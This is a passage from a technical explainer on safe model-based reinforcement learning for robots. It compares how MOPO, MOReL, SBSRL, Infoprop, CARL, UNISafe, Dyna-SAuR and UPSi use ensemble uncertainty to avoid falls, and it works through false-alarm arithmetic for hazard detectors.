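However, MOPO also penalizes harmless noise. Gravel that moves the robot up and down with a standard deviation of 46 mm, but never makes it fall, receives the same penalty as the floor with one recorded fall. Lowering λ to allow walking on gravel also weakens the response to the fall. In unfamiliar states, the penalty depends on predicted variances that the training data do not constrain. Even so, Lu and colleagues found that predicted noise ranked model errors almost as well as disagreement did.

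### MOReL: a halt in unknown regions

Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, also learn from a fixed dataset, but they use disagreement to divide states and actions into known and unknown ones. For a chosen threshold c, the model's next state is

$$\begin{cases}\text{HALT} & \text{if } \max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\rVert>c\\ \text{the usual prediction} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

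HALT is an artificial state with a large negative reward, and the agent cannot leave it. A policy trained in this model learns to treat an unknown region as a disaster.

With a threshold of 10 mm, MOReL halts the rollout on a wet tile for which the members predict means of 0, ±40 and ±80 mm, because the largest difference between them is 160 mm. On the dry floor after one fall, the largest difference is 2 mm, so MOReL classifies that floor as known and the policy walks across it.

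A halt is harder to outweigh than a modest penalty, because a valuable goal beyond the wet tiles might make up for a small penalty at each step, but a rollout that halts never reaches the goal. However, a disagreement of 9 mm at a step brings no penalty, while one of 11 mm ends the rollout. The policy therefore depends heavily on the scale of the disagreement, which Singh found to be far too small in RWM-U.

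### Opposite responses to noise and ignorance

*Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2021) treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In simplified form, its planner scores a sequence of actions by

$$\text{predicted return}-w_A\times\text{predicted noise}+w_E\times\text{disagreement}$$

where the engineer chooses the weights w_A and w_E. The planner avoids noise because more data will not remove it, and it seeks disagreement because a visit will provide data that reduce it. A separate constraint limits the predicted probability of entering states that the engineer has marked as unsafe.

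After one fall on the dry floor, the noise term would steer the robot away, as in MOPO. The disagreement term would attract the robot to the first wet tile, whereas MOReL would halt. Only the safety constraint could then keep the robot off the tile, and only if the ensemble members predicted a fall there. A disagreement of a few centimetres about the robot's height would not trigger the constraint.

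A planner should reward or penalize disagreement depending on whether the robot can survive a mistake. A bonus makes sense in a simulator or on a padded floor, but not where the first mistake destroys the robot.

### A constraint under every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a policy to be safe under each of several plausible models instead of on average. The engineer defines a cost, such as 1 for a fall, and a limit d on the expected cost of an episode. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples M dynamics models and looks for a rewarding policy π that satisfies

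$$J_c(\pi,f^m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(x_t,a_t)\right]\leq d\qquad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M$$

where f^m is a sampled model, x_t the state, a_t the action and T the length of the episode. The algorithm tightens the limit slightly to allow for errors in the samples.

Suppose four models predict that a policy causes no falls and a fifth predicts that it causes one. If a fall counts as 1, the average prediction is 0.2, which would satisfy a limit of 0.25, but SBSRL rejects the policy because the fifth model's prediction exceeds the limit.

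A filter that rejects a policy whenever any model rejects it will reject more safe policies as the number of models grows. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of safe policies, independently of the others, a filter with five models rejects 23% of them and one with 20 models rejects 64%.

The theory nevertheless calls for many models, because at least one must be close to the truth. Let q be a lower bound on the chance that one sampled function is close enough in a single dimension of the state. For a state with d_x dimensions, the number of models that gives a probability of at least 1 − δ of including a close one is

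$$M\geq\frac{\log\delta}{\log\left(1-q^{\,d_x}\right)}$$

With q at 10% and δ at 5%, this requires 29 models in one dimension, about 30,000 in four dimensions and about 3 × 10¹⁷ in 17 dimensions. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as conservative and report that far fewer models suffice in practice. Their theory covers Gaussian processes, but they also tested a version with neural ensembles on simulated benchmarks, and they report safe online learning on a real robot.

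SBSRL also uses epistemic uncertainty to explore. It requires the robot's path to provide enough new information, which changes a policy that would otherwise stay in familiar states. The safety constraint still applies. When the robot first reaches a wet tile, widely varying samples from a Gaussian process might include one that predicts a fall, and the constraint would then block the step. With a collapsed ensemble, whose members make nearly the same predictions, the constraint would permit it.

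The guarantee requires a starting policy that is safe under every model the prior allows and a cost function specified by the engineer, both of which depend on knowledge from outside the robot's record. The theory also assumes Gaussian noise, so it does not cover the two-peaked distribution of outcomes on the dry floor.

Even with a perfect model, the designer must still choose a limit on expected cost. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 risk of falling at each step, and an episode lasts 500 steps or until the first fall. The robot will fall in 39% of its episodes. If each fall has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.39 per episode, which a limit of 0.5 would allow.

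### Infoprop: stopping rollouts that lose information

Frauenknecht and colleagues describe Infoprop, a way of running rollouts that removes the members' disagreement from the predicted randomness and stops when too much disagreement has accumulated. It treats the members' predictions as noisy readings of one true distribution. For a single dimension and E members, it first combines them into a Gaussian with variance and mean

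$$\bar\sigma^2=\left(\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}\right)^{-1}\qquad\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}$$

Members that predict less noise therefore have more influence. Infoprop then measures the variance of the members' means around this combined mean, written σ_Δ², and calculates

$$K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}$$

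K is close to 1 when disagreement between the members is small relative to the noise, and close to 0 when it is much larger than the noise. At each step, Infoprop draws a next state from the ensemble and moves it toward the combined mean, keeping a fraction K of its deviation from that mean. The remaining uncertainty about the corresponding real state has variance (1 − K)σ̄².

A rollout stops if the entropy of this remaining uncertainty exceeds a threshold on any single step, which catches abrupt moves into unfamiliar states. It also stops if the running total of that entropy exceeds a second threshold, which catches small errors that build up over a long rollout.

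The next table compares Infoprop's ratio with the quantities that MOPO and MOReL use. The wet-tile example assumes that every member predicts a noise variance of 100 mm².

| Quantity | Dry floor, no fall | Dry floor, one fall | First wet tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 100 mm² | 2,096 mm² | 100 mm² |
| Largest difference between means (MOReL) | 0.7 mm | 2 mm | 160 mm |
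| Ratio K (Infoprop) | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.03 |

MOPO's measure is the only one that responds strongly to the fall, but it doesn't respond to the wet tile, as the other two do. Infoprop also reduces the fall's effect on the noise. In the typical split, the members' average predicted variance is 899 mm², but the combined variance is 224 mm² because the two members that never trained on the fall have the most influence. The rollout then has a standard deviation of 15 mm instead of 30 mm.

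This weighting is sound if the method's assumptions hold. One of them is that each member predicts at least as much noise as the environment contains. Two members break that assumption on the dry floor, where they predict a variance of 100 mm² and the true variance is 1,099 mm².

Frauenknecht and colleagues report that, with Infoprop, a one-wheeled robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real interaction. Accurate rollouts alone do not make exploration safe, though, because a policy can still choose actions that end in a crash.

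### CARL: planning for the worst particles

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARL, an early safety experiment that modified PETS to score plans more cautiously. CARL first trains an ensemble in varied environments where failures do no harm, such as simulators, then adapts to a new environment where failures can do harm.

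One version of CARL scores a plan by its worst particles. In the earlier choice between a shortcut and a detour, where a fall was worth 0, the shortcut had the higher average, 10.4. But the worst 20% of the shortcut's particles average 0, compared with 10 for the detour, so this version takes the detour. Another version estimates the probability of a catastrophe and subtracts a penalty for it. It requires the engineer to specify which states are catastrophic, whereas the worst-particle version only needs failures to have low reward.

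The tests covered driving, balancing a pole on a cart, a running half-cheetah and robotic manipulation. The researchers report that the method had fewer failures and higher rewards than other adaptation methods, so caution did not reduce reward overall. The new environments had unfamiliar dynamics, but training had included catastrophes, which gave the ensemble examples of what to avoid. The method could still miss a random 1 in 1,000 fall, because even the worst-particle score leaves out a fall that no particle samples.

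### A latent filter that treats unfamiliar steps as failures

A safety filter leaves the task policy as it is and replaces individual actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) introduced UNISafe, a filter for robots that work from camera images. It combines a classifier for failures labelled in the training data with an ensemble that predicts the next latent state. The ensemble's disagreement u, measured by a divergence between whole distributions, counts as a failure when it exceeds a threshold ε. The safety margin of a latent state z is

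$$\ell(z,u)=\min\left\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\right\}$$

The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if disagreement is too high, and κ sets the relative scale of the two parts. The filter then learns how low the margin will drop if the robot behaves as safely as it can from now on. Leaving out a discount factor, this value is

$$V(z_t)=\min\left\{\ell(z_t,u_t),\ \max_{a}V(z_{t+1})\right\}$$

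When the value predicted for the task policy's action is too low, the filter substitutes the action that leads to the highest value. Because the formula takes a minimum over time, one step with high disagreement keeps the value low even if the attractor effect later returns the rollout to familiar states.

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures, so the unsafe region was entirely unfamiliar. The filter rejected 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. When it used the largest predicted noise as its uncertainty measure, as in MOPO, it rejected 88% and accepted 78%. A density estimate based only on the predicted latent state rejected just 56% of unsafe states. The learned model can predict that a car entering the unfamiliar region will reappear somewhere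 safe, so the predicted state looks familiar even though the transition does not.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The 3,000 training trajectories included successes and failures. The table gives results from 1,000 random starts. A timeout is a run that ends with neither success nor failure. The last column gives the share of actions the filter replaced.

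| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and divergence (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

UNISafe halved the failures and completed more tasks than the unfiltered policy, so caution improved performance overall, despite more timeouts. The paper reports that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the rate for the variance of means was two percentage points lower, a difference within sampling error. UNISafe had a clearer advantage over the variance of means in timeouts, which were far less frequent.

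The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with training data that included 90 failures. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter that accounted only for known failures.

In all these tests, the new danger came from unfamiliar states and actions. The block toppled in 41% of unfiltered runs, so these failures were also far from rare. The researchers acknowledge that their filter does not account for aleatoric uncertainty and that its Gaussian predictions may not suit outcome distributions with several peaks. Both limitations apply to a random fall on the dry floor.

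### Dyna-SAuR: learning a filter inside the model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains the safety filter and the task policy in Infoprop rollouts. The algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, requires an initial dataset and a definition of failure. It also counts leaving the region where the model is certain as a failure. The filter's reward is 1 for each step that is both safe and certain. Any other step gives a reward of −100 and ends the rollout.

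For each state, the filter sets a boundary in the space of possible actions and replaces any action on the wrong side with the nearest permitted one. Training also rewards the filter for permitting as many actions as possible. The robot then acts through this filter and collects new data for retraining the ensemble. As the region where the ensemble members agree grows, the filter can permit more actions.

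The researchers compared Dyna-SAuR with two safe-learning methods and an Infoprop agent that had no safety filter, using ten random seeds on two simulated tasks. In a version of cart-pole, the cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without running off it or letting the pole tilt more than about 24°. In Walker, a two-legged robot had to move forward while keeping its height and tilt within limits.

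On cart and pole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any other method. Its reward matched or exceeded that of the other safe-learning methods but was lower than that of the unfiltered Infoprop agent. That agent also restricted its rollouts to regions where the model was certain, so the comparison suggests that explicitly avoiding failures matters a great deal.

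These counts exclude the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for cart and pole and 4 million for Walker. The controllers that collected this data had no safety constraints and replaced every second action with a random one. The result therefore supports the claim that a robot can learn safely after extensive unsafe exploration or with existing records, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn safely from its first step.

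The researchers also checked the model on a grid of cart-and-pole states. Its one-step error was below 0.01 for every state and action it classified as certain. It was also accurate in many states outside the certain region, so the filter was stricter than necessary. On Walker, performance levelled off early, and the researchers identify slow growth of the certain region as a limitation. A filter that keeps the robot away from unfamiliar states also prevents it from collecting the data the model needs to learn about them.

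Both tasks have hazards that the robot can anticipate from its state and action, such as a cart moving too fast toward the end of its track. Neither task tests a random failure in the middle of the region where the model is certain.

### UPSi: checking a set of possible futures

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, plan a safe continuation every time the robot is about to act. Their filter, UPSi, looks for the action closest to the proposed one for which a sequence of later actions satisfies three conditions:

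- All predicted states stay within safety limits that the engineer has specified.
- Infoprop's ratio K, averaged over the dimensions of the state, stays above a threshold at every step.
- The plan ends in a set of states from which the robot can remain safe.

UPSi surrounds the predicted path with an ellipsoid that should contain every possible outcome, instead of sampling particles. The ellipsoid grows with the noise at each step and with an upper limit on the calculation's error. If the noise estimate is right, this avoids the risk that 20 sampled particles miss an outcome by chance.

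The proof assumes that the real noise is bounded, that each member predicts at least as much noise as the environment contains, and that the average prediction is unbiased. On the dry floor after one fall, K is 0.995, so UPSi would classify the floor as certain. An ellipsoid scaled to contain 99% of outcomes under the combined variance of 224 mm² would extend about 39 mm from the predicted height, so a fall of 1,000 mm would lie far outside it.

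In a cart-pole test, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. That is enough trajectories to reveal a 1 in 1,000 event, but the simulator's truncated Gaussian noise cannot produce one.

The researchers then used a simplified filter with MBPO on a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone with a 12-dimensional state, running eight seeds per task. They mainly compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses a probabilistic ensemble but does not restrict the robot to certain regions. UPSi had fewer safety violations than XMPSC, and the difference was larger on the cart and pole and the drone. Its rewards were similar to unfiltered MBPO's.

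These results support avoiding unfamiliar regions, but they do not test the guarantee, because the proof does not hold for the simplified filter. This filter calculates the ellipsoids less precisely and sometimes allows constraint violations when it cannot find a valid plan. Frauenknecht and colleagues also list slow optimisation as a main limitation, which could prevent a real robot from running the filter at every step.

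### How often would an alarm be right?

All these filters have to decide how much disagreement is too much. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector flags 95% of hazardous steps and 5% of safe ones. In a million steps, it flags 950 of the 1,000 hazardous steps and 49,950 of the 999,000 safe ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{950}{950+49{,}950}\approx 1.9\%$$

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 0.095% of safe steps. If the robot falls once an hour, or once in 180,000 steps, the original detector would raise about 9,500 false alarms for every correct one.

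Acting on a detector's alarms can be worthwhile even if only 2% of them are correct. If responding to a true alarm always prevents the fall, responding is worthwhile when a fall is more than about 54 times as bad as an unnecessary response. A broken robot could easily be thousands of times as bad as a slightly slower step. But at 50 steps a second, the detector raises 2.5 false alarms per second, so a robot that stopped for a second each time would hardly move.

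Waiting for two alarms in a row could reduce false alarms. If errors on successive steps were independent, the detector would flag 90% of hazards and 0.25% of safe steps, and 27% of its alarms would be correct. In practice, an unfamiliar but harmless floor can raise disagreement for many steps in a row, so the improvement would be smaller. The robot would also have one less step of warning.

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction on familiar trajectories that it kept out of training. For each trajectory it finds a level that disagreement rarely exceeds, and then chooses a threshold above most of these levels. This limits false alarms on similar trajectories, but it gives no guarantee about the share of hazards that the filter catches. In the simulated car test, moving the threshold by 0.3 in either direction had very unequal effects:

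| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated value − 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated value | 93% | 95% |
| Calibrated value + 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

Raising the threshold made the filter accept another 5% of safe states but miss more than half of the unsafe ones. A threshold that works for one set of hazards may not work for another, and an engineer cannot measure the miss rate for hazards absent from the data.

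The 1.9% figure is also optimistic for rare outcomes, because it is based on a detector that flags hazardous steps more often than safe ones. On the dry floor, the detector cannot tell them apart in advance, so if it flags 5% of ordinary steps, it will also flag only 5% of the steps that end in a fall. A fall then follows 1 in 1,000 alarms, the same as the rate of falls across all steps, whatever the threshold.
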